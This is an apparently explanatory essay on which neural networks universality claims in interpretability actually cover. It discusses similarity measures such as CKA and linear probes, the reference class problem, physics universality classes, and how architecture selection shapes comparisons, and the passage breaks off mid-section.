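# Which neural networks does a universality claim cover?

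## What does a universality claim about neural networks say?

Universality in neural networks is the idea that networks trained separately end up alike on the inside. They might learn the same features, arrange their inputs in the same way, or follow the same numerical laws, even when their designs differ. This matters for interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes, because analyzing one network is slow and new models replace old ones quickly. If networks resemble each other, findings from one carry over to the next, so researchers don't have to start again with each model.

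One of the best-known cases comes from image recognition. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described curve detectors, which are units in a network's early layers that each respond to curved edges at a particular angle and together cover the full circle of angles. The evidence that these units detect curves is good. The team set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They wrote that curve detectors turn up "in every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined".

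They name AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3, VGG19, residual networks and some plain convolutional networks. All of these models are convolutional, meaning that they slide the same small filters across an image. The training data they mention are ImageNet and Places365, two large collections of photographs. A small filter sliding over photographs is about the most likely place for a curve detector to form. So the statement is true of the models they examined, but we can't infer from it what to expect of networks built differently.

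More recent work covers a far wider variety of models than four or five convolutional networks. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999 and finds the same repeating patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, in "every pretrained model we examine". These models include GPT-2, several that are not transformers, and word embeddings from the 2010s. But all of them learned from human text, and the raw frequencies of numbers in text show the same pattern without any network.

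### Architectures and their parts

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task and its learning rule. The architecture is a function $f(x;\theta)$, a fixed plan of operations and connections. The weights $\theta$ are the numbers that fill in the plan. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how badly the network does its task:

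$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the size of each step. The random seed sets the random parts of training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the training data. Comparing two runs that differ only in seed is the weakest test of universality. A test across architectures always changes the seed too, because networks with different architectures cannot start from the same weights.

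Most of the designs that matter here process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A **transformer** turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP, a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as taking information from the vectors of some tokens and adding it to the vector of another.

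The adding happens through a **residual connection**, which adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. The running sum is called the residual stream, and in a transformer all information passes between layers through it. Rotating the stream's whole space, along with the weight matrices that read from or write to it, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning.

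The **LSTM** (long short-term memory), introduced in 1997, is the classic recurrent network. It processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a state of fixed size. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, set how much of the old state to keep and how much new material to add: $c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ g_t$. The gates depend on the network's own previous output, so step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished, which is a serious handicap on modern hardware.

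A **state-space model** such as Mamba also carries a fixed-size state but drops that dependence. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) writes Mamba's update as $h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$, where $c_i$ comes from the current token and a few just before it. The new state is a linear function of the old one, so a computer can combine many steps in parallel. Each Mamba layer then adds its result to a residual stream, as a transformer layer does.

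A **mixture of experts** replaces one component of a network, usually the transformer's MLP, with many parallel versions that have different weights. A small router scores these "experts" for each token and sends the token to the highest-scoring few. The rest of the transformer is normally unchanged.

Networks with "different architectures" can differ very little or quite a lot. For their controlled comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and a Gated DeltaNet, a modern linear recurrent network. Both had 12 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the same kind of MLP and normalization. They differed mainly in the mechanism that passes information along the sequence. Their LSTM differed more, with no normalization, no MLP of that kind, and about half as many weights outside its token embeddings.

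### Features, representations and laws

The modern discussion starts from a sentence in Olah and colleagues: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They labeled the claim speculative and called their evidence "anecdotal". They also compared the claim with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong.

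They said that better evidence would require researchers to identify several features and show that the same features form in many models. Finding correlated features would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same pictures. Researchers would then have to show that the same weights connect the features in each model. If all this held in the strongest sense, the field could draw up a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

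Later authors restate the hypothesis in ways that are not equivalent. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes it as the idea that "similar networks trained on similar data" form similar circuits. Wang and colleagues describe it as the idea that "different neural networks" converge on similar algorithms. The second wording covers a convolutional network and an LSTM, but whether the first does depends on what counts as similar.

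Researchers also disagree somewhat about what the networks are supposed to share. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), distinguishes weak universality, where networks implement the same algorithm in different internal codes, from strong universality, where the codes also match. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models of computer code across two programming languages. The same concepts had dedicated circuits in both models, but the models processed them at different depths and built up the circuits differently across layers.

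*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says the universality hypothesis "lacks operational specification" and proposes one, under which two training runs learn the same features if some rotation lines up their feature directions. This is a sensible criterion for transformers, because their residual stream has no special coordinates. It also implies that, after the rotation, tools that work on activations should transfer between runs better than tools that work on weights. The paper's own tests agree with this, but they used only transformers (a two-layer model and Pythia-70m, a small language model).

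The claim about **representations** concerns the overall arrangement of inputs in a network's internal space, meaning which inputs lie close together and which lie far apart, rather than individual features. Two networks can share this layout even if none of their individual neurons match. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, hold that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Their vision sample contains 78 models of "varying architectures": 61 ResNets (convolutional networks with residual connections) and 17 vision transformers. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reconsiders some authors' broader proposal that artificial networks and brains all arrive at the same representational structure.

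Claims about **large-scale laws** mostly don't describe the network's internals. The standard example is the neural scaling law, in which the final loss falls along a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes) as engineers add compute, data or weights. Simon and colleagues add that the law holds "within an architectural family", a condition people often forget when they cite the result, and that its exponent may depend on details of the architecture and the optimizer. Another example is sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. When a typical network trains by gradient descent on the full dataset, sharpness climbs to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. Simon and colleagues show this for three architectures on one small image dataset.

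Their section on universality borrows from physics, where very different materials can behave identically at large scales because the small details stop mattering. They cite broader evidence than Olah and colleagues do, though it still comes from familiar designs. Convolutional networks and transformers reach similar accuracy on images once researchers match compute, data and training recipe. Image generators built on transformers and on UNets, a convolutional design, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Studies of representations, including that of Huh and colleagues, find similarity across seeds, widths and architectures. They also cite theoretical proofs about simplified systems, namely random-feature models and deep linear networks. The section doesn't mention recurrent networks, state-space models or mixtures of experts.

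### The form of the claim

All of these statements fit one template: for every network $N$ in a population $P$, a property $Q$ holds, up to a similarity measure $M$ and a tolerance $t$. Some properties belong to a single network, such as having curve detectors. Others belong to pairs, and then the claim reads

$$\text{for all } N, N' \text{ in } P: \quad M(N, N') \ge t.$$

"Converging" adds a trend to this, namely that $M(N, N')$ rises as networks get larger or more capable.

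Filling in the template for the main sources gives the following.

| Source | Property $Q$ | Measure $M$ | Wording of the population $P$ | Networks examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Same features and circuits | Inspection of individual units | "across models and tasks" | Convolutional image networks |
| Huh and colleagues | Same layout of inputs | Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap | "Neural networks" | ResNets, vision transformers, transformer language models |
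| Wang and colleagues | Features that fire on the same text | Maximum pairwise correlation | "different neural networks" | A transformer and two modern recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV |
| Fu and colleagues | Periodic number representations | Fourier spectrum, linear probes | "every pretrained model we examine" | Transformers, recurrent models, word embeddings |
| Simon and colleagues, on scaling | Loss follows a power law | Fit to a straight line on log axes | "within an architectural family" | One family at a time |

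The entries for $Q$ and $M$ are specific enough for another researcher to check, but most entries for $P$ are only a plural noun. Scaling laws are the exception in this table, and there are a few others outside it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) studies independently trained copies of one architecture and states that limit in its title. *What, Where, and How* states that its conclusions apply within its own two-by-two design, and that comparing two models cannot show which difference between them caused the result.

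A claim about "every" network is testable only to the extent that its population $P$ is well defined. A single exception inside $P$ refutes the claim. But when nobody has stated $P$, a defender can always reply that the exception was never meant to count, and a critic can produce some absurd design that no one had in mind. Still, Olah and colleagues deliberately proposed a bold version to give others something to test, and a young field can't be expected to know its boundaries in advance. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem finding the largest range of settings in which representations converge, which amounts to asking what $P$ is.

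Universality claims often don't state a tolerance either. Huh and colleagues report that agreement between language and vision models rises with capability, to a score of 0.16 out of a possible 1. They say they don't know whether this score reflects strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Four measures recur in this literature, and a toy example shows how they work. Suppose two networks, each with two neurons, process the same four pictures.

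| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Red square | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Blue circle | (−2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Blue square | (−2, −1) | (−1, −2) |

In both networks, the first neuron encodes color and the second encodes shape, but network A gives more weight to color and network B to shape.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the two networks' tables of similarities between pictures. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a tool for comparing trained networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. In its linear form,

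$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) offers a helpful reading: treat each centered similarity table as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two. It runs from 0 to 1. For the toy networks, $Y^\top X$ has 8 and 8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 128. The matrices $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ have 16 and 4 on their diagonals, in opposite order, and the denominator comes to 272. The score is 128/272, or about 0.47.

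Rotating a network's space, reordering its neurons or multiplying all its activations by one constant leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, and this is exactly how A and B differ. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because they proved that a measure which ignores all invertible linear changes, including stretching, gives every pair of full-rank representations the same score once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. CKA can also pick up differences in design, as in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), where the scores cluster by the type of recurrent architecture.

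**Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap** ignores most of the similarity table and asks only which inputs lie closest together. For input $i$, let $S_A(i)$ and $S_B(i)$ be the sets of its $k$ nearest neighbors in the two networks. The score is

$$m(i) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lvert S_A(i) \cap S_B(i) \rvert,$$

averaged over all inputs. In network A the nearest neighbor of the red circle is the red square. In network B it is the blue circle. The same mismatch occurs for every picture, so with $k = 1$ the overlap is 0. With $k = 2$ it jumps to 1, since both networks place the picture that differs in color and shape farthest away. Four pictures are of course absurdly few, and the choice of $k$ matters less violently in real use. Huh and colleagues took $k = 10$ among roughly a thousand inputs. Two unrelated sets of ten would then overlap by about 0.01 on average, which puts their 0.16 well above chance and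 a long way below full agreement.

**Maximum pairwise correlation** works on individual features. Single neurons are a poor unit for comparing architectures, because they often respond to several unrelated things and because a neuron in one design may have no counterpart in another. Researchers therefore first train a sparse autoencoder on each network. This is a small auxiliary network that rebuilds an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions,

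$$\hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A penalty on the sizes of the $f_i$ keeps most of them at zero for any given input. Wang and colleagues then ran the same million tokens through a transformer and a Mamba model. For each transformer feature $i$ they recorded the best match among all Mamba features $j$:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \; \mathrm{corr}(v_i, v_j),$$

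where $v_i$ lists how strongly feature $i$ fires on each token and $\mathrm{corr}$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation.

In the toy case, an autoencoder might find a "red" feature that fires at 2, 2, 0, 0 in network A and at 1, 1, 0, 0 in network B. Correlation ignores the difference in strength, so the score is 1, and the other features match equally well. The measure runs in only one direction, so Mamba could have thousands of features with no match in the transformer without affecting the score. The team therefore also computed the reverse. The measure also takes the best match from almost 590,000 candidates (24 layers with 24,576 features each). Some fairly high correlations will arise by chance, so a raw average means little without a baseline.

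**Linear-probe accuracy, corrected for chance**, tests whether some specified piece of information is easy to read out of a network. The experimenter trains a linear classifier, the probe, on the activations and checks how often it is right. Raw accuracy misleads when the number of classes varies, because 50 percent is worthless with two classes and respectable with ten. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $T$ classes of equal size,

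$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An accuracy of 55 percent gives a kappa of 0.1 with two classes and 0.5 with ten. In the toy example a probe can read color perfectly from either network, and shape too, so kappa is 1 throughout. The same pair of networks has now scored 0.47, 0 (or 1, depending on $k$), 1 and 1.

The choice of property can matter as much in real networks. The periodic patterns that Fu and colleagues found everywhere are spikes in a Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly the number vectors repeat at each period. The team also trained probes to read a number's remainder after division by $T$ from its vector. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit, and the probe reached a kappa of 0.85, or about 87 percent accuracy, on the transformer and 0.78 on the Gated DeltaNet. The LSTM, trained on the same text, had a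 larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe did no better than chance. They also proved that a spike can be arbitrarily large even when no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing.

The claim "language models represent numbers with a period of ten" holds for every model tested, but "language models make a number's last digit linearly readable" is false for the LSTM. The second claim would hold if it were limited to transformers and modern linear recurrent networks, but the term "language models" doesn't indicate whether that restriction is fair.

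## Which networks could "all networks" mean?

The LSTM in the last example is a counterexample only if the claim covers LSTMs. Someone who writes that "neural networks" share a property could mean any of at least five groups of networks. The choice of group affects what would refute the claim and how useful it would be if true.

The widest group is every architecture anyone could write down. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (Philipp, 2021), a long study of architecture design, defines a neural network as essentially any model that engineers can apply gradient methods to. Even a useless design refutes a claim about this group if the claim fails for it. A true claim would be very valuable, because it would hold for every network anyone will ever build.

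A narrower group contains every architecture that gradient descent can train to do a given task well, whether or not anyone has tried it. To refute a claim about this group, a critic needs a network that does the task well but lacks the claimed property. If no such network exists, engineers can change the design without losing the property, as long as the network still does the task well.

The claim might instead cover only architectures now in use. A single deployed model without the property would refute it. Researchers could examine many of these networks directly, although companies keep the weights of many models private. Researchers could use the claim to tell which tools work on current models, but it would go out of date along with those models.

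Researchers who hope that today's findings will carry over to later models need a claim that covers the architectures people will build in the future. Nobody can test those architectures yet, so nobody can refute the claim until someone builds one that doesn't fit it.

Finally, "all networks" could mean all networks that satisfy the assumptions of some theorem. If the theorem's proof is correct, any network that lacks the claimed property must break one of the assumptions. Such a claim is most useful when the assumptions are easier to check on a new network than the property itself.

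Fu and colleagues' results on numbers show how much the choice matters. One example is the claim that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit from a language model's number vectors.

| Population | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|
| Every expressible architecture | No, the LSTM refutes it |
| Every architecture that gradient descent can train to competence | No, if the LSTM predicts text well enough to count as competent; otherwise nothing has refuted it |
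| Architectures now in use | Nothing has refuted it: the transformer and the Gated DeltaNet passed, and few current language models are LSTMs |
| Architectures that people will build | Unknown |
| A class that satisfies a theorem's assumptions | No theorem promises it, and Fu and colleagues proved that a periodic spike in the vectors is not enough |

The experiment is the same in every row.

### The reference class problem

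Philosophers of probability have argued about a very similar problem since the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a fifty-year-old man will survive the next ten years. He is English, a smoker and a mountaineer. Englishmen, smokers and mountaineers each have their own survival rate, and so does each combination of these groups. John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual belongs to indefinitely many such classes. Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But narrow classes contain few people, and two equally narrow classes can have different survival rates.

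Many philosophers treated this as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the rival classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations each have their own form of the problem. Other versions avoid it, but only because they give so little guidance about what to believe. Hájek's answer is that probability is always relative to a condition, so the man has no "real" chances apart from any class. He concedes that this leaves the practical problem of deciding which class to rely on.

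The practical problem also arises for networks. Even when a claim names its population $P$, a researcher with a new network has to decide which evidence applies to it. Suppose the network is a recurrent design with a standard MLP and normalization. In the controlled comparison by Fu and colleagues, last digits were readable in only one of the two recurrent networks, but in both of the networks with a standard MLP and normalization. If every member of $P$ had the property, the choice between these groups would not matter. But nobody has examined every member, so in practice the evidence is a frequency among the networks that researchers have tested.

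More data helps with the reference class problem only up to a point. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but cannot settle an individual case. Most comparisons of architectures involve a handful of designs, which is much closer to the individual case. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective considerations should constrain our beliefs. For networks, a good candidate would be a reason why the property forms.

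Statisticians also distinguish between the population (everything the claim is about), the sampling frame (the list a researcher could choose from) and the sample (what the researcher chose). In Huh and colleagues' vision study, the population is "neural networks", the frame is roughly the pretrained image models that anyone can download, and the sample is 78 models.

A bigger sample gives better information only about the frame it was drawn from. Suppose a researcher draws 78 models at random from a repository and finds curve detectors in all of them. The researcher can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 4 percent of the models in the repository lack curve detectors. But if the repository contains only a fifth of the population, the share of the whole population with curve detectors could be anywhere from about 20 to 100 percent. Testing 7,800 models from the same repository would barely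 narrow this range. And since engineers mostly publish models that trained well, the models outside it could easily be different.

Evidence about future architectures has to come from how people and programs look for new designs, because no list includes those architectures yet. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes an automated search and uses a language model to extract the components mentioned in 1,773 written motivations for its designs. The 105 best designs concentrated on gating and convolutions and rarely used exotic ideas, such as mechanisms inspired by physics. The other designs included a wider range of unusual components.

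This suggests that new architectures will keep using familiar parts, although a count of mentions is only a rough measure of what a design contains. This pattern may also reflect where automated searches look. Philipp complains that they end up at a local optimum close to their starting points, convolutional networks or LSTMs, which often go back decades. If someone finds a good design far from these, past agreement will be a poor guide to it.

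### Every architecture, and every architecture that works

A universality claim cannot hold for every possible architecture. For example, a network that multiplies its input by zero cannot learn curve detectors, however it is trained.

Some fairly sensible designs also fail. Philipp generated hundreds of fully connected and convolutional architectures, partly at random, from popular components. He trained each fully connected architecture with 40 different starting learning rates and each convolutional one with 20. Some architectures did no better than random guessing at any of these rates. A wider sample that included less familiar components would presumably contain many more failures.

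Weakening the claim to "most architectures" makes it depend on how someone generates the architectures, because there are infinitely many. A program that stacks random layers and one that rewires random connections will produce different majorities. Philipp lists as a limitation that any result he aggregates across architectures depends on the exact set he chose.

Restricting the claim to architectures that gradient descent can train to competence excludes the useless designs, but which architectures qualify depends on the training method. Philipp retrained many of his fully connected networks without early stopping, using 60 starting learning rates spread over almost 30 orders of magnitude. Some that had looked untrainable then reached almost zero error on the training data. He says that without 64-bit arithmetic, he would have concluded that highly nonlinear architectures cannot learn at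 all. Some of these networks still failed on new data, so which architectures qualify also depends on whether competence means fitting the training examples or generalizing beyond them.

More seriously, competence might already imply the shared property, which would make the claim true but trivial. For example, some image classifiers end with a linear map from the final hidden layer to the class scores. If such a classifier is 95 percent accurate, a linear probe on that layer can also be 95 percent accurate, because the linear map is itself such a probe. We therefore know without an experiment that every accurate classifier of this form has the property, whatever the rest of its architecture.

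Most properties that interest researchers are different. The two toy networks in the earlier example held the same information about the four pictures, so either could support a perfect classifier, but their CKA was only 0.47. More generally, an engineer can add a fixed layer that stretches some directions of a network's internal space and have the next layer undo the stretch. This keeps the outputs the same but can change CKA and the nearest neighbors at the stretched layer.

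To test whether competence implies a property, it is reasonable to ask whether anyone could build, even by hand, a network that has the same outputs but lacks the property. If they could, competence does not imply the property, and finding it in many trained networks is a discovery about their designs, training or data.

Some cases fall in between, because competence might imply a property empirically but not logically. *Neural Redshift* (2024) proposes that each architecture is biased toward functions of a certain complexity, even when its weights are random, and that it generalizes well if this complexity matches that of the function it has to learn. If this is right, all the architectures that do well on one task have similar biases. That would be informative, since it could have been false, but it would mostly be a fact about what the task requires.

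Philipp's main result is of the same kind. He measures how nonlinear a network is before training and finds that it can reach the lowest test error only if this value is neither too small nor too large. Two networks could have the same value without sharing any features.

### How physicists fix the population

For some systems, physicists have a better way to decide what a universality claim covers. They derive the population from a theory.

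Take a fluid in a sealed container near its critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and vapor disappears. Just below the critical temperature $T_c$, the difference in density shrinks as

$$\rho_{\text{liquid}} - \rho_{\text{vapor}} \propto (T_c - T)^{\beta}, \qquad \beta \approx 0.33.$$

Water and xenon have different critical temperatures, about 647 and 290 kelvin, but the same exponent $\beta$. This exponent also describes how magnetization vanishes in a magnet whose atoms can point only up or down.

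Systems that share such exponents form a universality class. A system's class depends mainly on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point, and the range of the forces. In a magnet whose atoms can point in any direction, $\beta$ is about 0.37. In a two-dimensional magnet whose atoms can point only up or down, it is exactly 1/8. Chemical details change $T_c$ but not $\beta$.

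The details stop mattering because fluctuations near the critical point extend over distances much larger than an atom. Physicists calculate this effect using the renormalization group. They replace each small block of atoms with its average, rescale the result to the original size, work out the effective forces between blocks, and repeat.

Some parameters shrink each time the averaging is repeated. A parameter that halves every time is about a thousand times smaller after ten steps, so it has no effect on large-scale behavior. A few others grow, such as the distance from the critical temperature. Two systems belong to the same class if, at their critical points, repeated averaging leads them to the same end point.

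The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining why a fluid and a magnet behave alike requires showing why their many differences don't matter, as well as listing what they have in common. The renormalization group provides a way to do this. Critics reply that the shared dimension and symmetry still explain the behavior. Either way, physicists can use the calculation to work out which systems belong to the class and why a magnet with long-range forces may fall outside it.

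Simon and colleagues frame their open problem about converging representations as a search for "representation universality classes". Some researchers have tried to measure such classes in recurrent networks, but there is no established procedure for averaging away the details of an architecture to see which differences remain. Simon and colleagues expect their proposed theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks, and they accept this limit because they want a simple account of the networks they care about.

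### A theory that leaves out the architecture

In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) try to describe learning without mentioning the architecture. They split a network at some hidden layer into an encoder, which turns each input into a hidden representation, and a decoder, which turns that representation into an output. They assume that both are smooth functions and consider just two training examples, with inputs $x_1, x_2$ and target outputs $y_1, y_2$. If the two hidden representations start close together, both functions are approximately linear in the region between them.

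In their boldest assumption, Van Rossem and Saxe apply gradient descent directly to the slopes of these linear functions, as though the network could change them freely. In a real network, gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the slopes of the encoder and decoder change as a result. They expect this to be a fair approximation when the network is large and flexible. The architecture then enters the equations for the representations only through the starting values and two effective learning rates, $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder.

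They also restrict themselves to cases where the two representations move together or apart without rotating. This leaves three equations in three quantities. One is the squared distance between the representations, $\lVert dh \rVert^2$. Another is the squared distance between the predicted outputs, $\lVert dy \rVert^2$. The third compares the predictions with the targets:

$$w = \lVert dy \rVert^2 - dy \cdot (y_2 - y_1).$$

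The distance between the representations changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert dh \rVert^2 = -\frac{1}{\tau_h}\,\lVert x_2 - x_1 \rVert^2\, w.$$

If the predictions differ in the right direction but by less than the targets do, $w$ is negative and the representations move apart. Once the predictions differ by exactly as much as the targets do, $w$ is zero and the movement stops. If the two targets are identical but the predictions still differ, $w$ is positive and the representations move closer.

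With small initial weights, the system settles at

$$\lVert dh \rVert^2 = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;\lVert x_2 - x_1 \rVert\,\lVert y_2 - y_1 \rVert.$$

In the main experiment the inputs were 0.5 apart and the targets 1 apart, so with equal learning rates the squared distance between the two inputs' representations would end at 0.5. With identical targets it would end at zero, and the inputs would share one representation. With large initial weights, the final distance depends on the inputs and the random starting weights, and hardly at all on the targets. This is further evidence that networks can learn the same task with quite different internal layouts.

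Van Rossem and Saxe compared these predictions with 11 networks. The standard one had 20 fully connected layers of 500 units. Five variants had convolutions, skip (residual) connections, dropout (which switches off random units during training), fewer layers or narrower layers. Another five had different activation functions, or none. After the researchers fitted the two learning rates to each network, the theory matched all three curves quite well. The fitted rates are a bit like a fluid's critical temperature, which varies between systems while the form of the law stays the same.

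None of the 11 was a transformer or a recurrent network. The researchers also set the scale of the initial weights separately for each architecture so that the data rather than the random start would shape the representation. The scale ranged from 0.1 for the network with skip connections to 1.7 for one of the activation functions. The theory therefore covers architectures only when they have suitable starting weights.

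The theory stops working at very large initial weights because the representations start too far apart for the linear approximation to hold. In the standard network, the theory is accurate only in the second half of the layers, because the earlier layers have not yet brought the representations close together.

The theory can also fail on simple tasks. The XOR task has four examples, and the output is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, so the examples form two pairs with matching outputs. The theory predicts that both pairs merge. They did in the 20-layer network, but only one pair merged in a two-layer network.

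Larger datasets are harder still, because the equations cover only two examples at a time. For 100 images of handwritten digits, the researchers first had to adjust predicted distances that could not all hold at once. The adjusted distances had a correlation of 0.70 with the measured ones, or 0.51 without the diagonal blocks of the distance table. The researchers see no clear way to extend the approach to larger datasets.

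Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the XOR failure to the small network's lack of flexibility. They may be right, but they offer no way to measure flexibility in advance, so it is hard to say which networks the theory covers. Flexibility must also depend on the task as well as the architecture. The network without an activation function can compute only linear functions. It still matched the theory, presumably because a straight line can pass through any two points, but it could not learn XOR.

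Physicists use the renormalization group to show that details stop mattering, whereas van Rossem and Saxe assume that they do and then check the consequences. Their results are encouraging for deep feedforward networks on tiny problems but give little reason to expect the same of a transformer trained on text.

### Geometry that comes from the text

A theory can also place the main condition in the data. Language models tend to arrange the months of the year in a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain this by how often words appear near each other. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together within a short window of text, and let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$. They define

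$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)},$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would produce. Word-embedding models such as word2vec give each word one vector, and training makes the dot products of these vectors approximate $M$. Anyone who knows $M$ can therefore work out the geometry without training a model.

The key condition is that $M$ depends only on how far apart two months are, so January and March should have the same value as June and August. The researchers call this translation symmetry.

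An example with the four seasons shows why it produces a circle. Suppose $M$ is 0.8 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighboring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. The following vectors reproduce all of these values, up to rounding:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.77, 0, 0.45) |
| Summer | (0, 0.77, 0.45) |
| Autumn | (−0.77, 0, 0.45) |
| Winter | (0, −0.77, 0.45) |

The last coordinate is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons in order at the corners of a square. Any other set of vectors with these dot products is a rotation or mirror image of this one. With twelve months, the square becomes a circle, plus some smaller ripples.

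The general result is that the vectors consist of sine and cosine waves around the year. In real text, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with distance in time. For many evenly spaced words, the wave with $n$ cycles per year then has an amplitude proportional to

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 \pi^2 n^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. If $\sigma = 1$, the two-cycle wave is about half as large as the one-cycle wave. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same approach gives them an open, rippled curve. Because the slow waves dominate, a linear probe can estimate the year from only a few directions.

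Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on English Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer language model. The irregularities in the word embeddings also appear to come from the text. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the symmetry weakens, and the curve of years has kinks at those dates.

They also erased all the information about which months occur together, and the circle still appeared in word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Many other words are seasonal, such as "ski" and "beach", and how often they occur with each month is enough to recover the months' order. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

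On this account, the population consists of networks paired with training data, and the symmetry condition concerns only the data. The claim would be false if a model learned from ordinary English and captured these co-occurrence statistics but did not arrange the months in a circle. If the claim is true, researchers can predict part of a network's geometry before training it. But some similarities between architectures also become less informative. If a transformer and a state-space model both arrange the months in a circle, that is weak evidence that they compute in similar ways, because a table of word counts contains the same circle.

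The proof covers only word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the principles behind the geometry are largely "architecture-agnostic", and they cite evidence that large language models learn simple word-pair statistics before more complex patterns. But the larger models in their main comparisons, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, are both transformers from the same family.

Design choices also clearly affected the results. Gemma 2 2B splits years into separate digits, so years a century apart, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, have similar representations. For US states, the largest direction of variation in Gemma 2 2B picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as New York. The researchers left this direction out of the comparison because it reflects the tokenizer rather than geography. A model with a different tokenizer might well share the map of the states, but there is no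 reason to expect it to share that direction.

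## How are architectures selected, and can selection alone make them look alike?

An architecture must pass several rounds of selection before anyone can compare its internals with another's. Its networks must train without breaking down, run fast on current chips and do well under a standard training recipe, and then somebody must publish the weights. Designers also copy parts from successful architectures, and they sometimes convert trained transformers into other designs. Copying and conversion make the architectures available for comparison more closely related, without removing any of them.

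### Training at depth

Very deep networks can perform badly even when they are able to represent a good solution. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain 56-layer convolutional network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the training data. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by passing its input unchanged through the extra layers, but training didn't find this solution. Residual connections fixed the problem, and nearly all large networks now have them.

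The original transformer normalized activations (rescaled them to a standard size) after each addition to the residual stream. Later transformers instead normalize the input of each attention or MLP layer. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* that every current implementation had made this switch because it makes training more effective.

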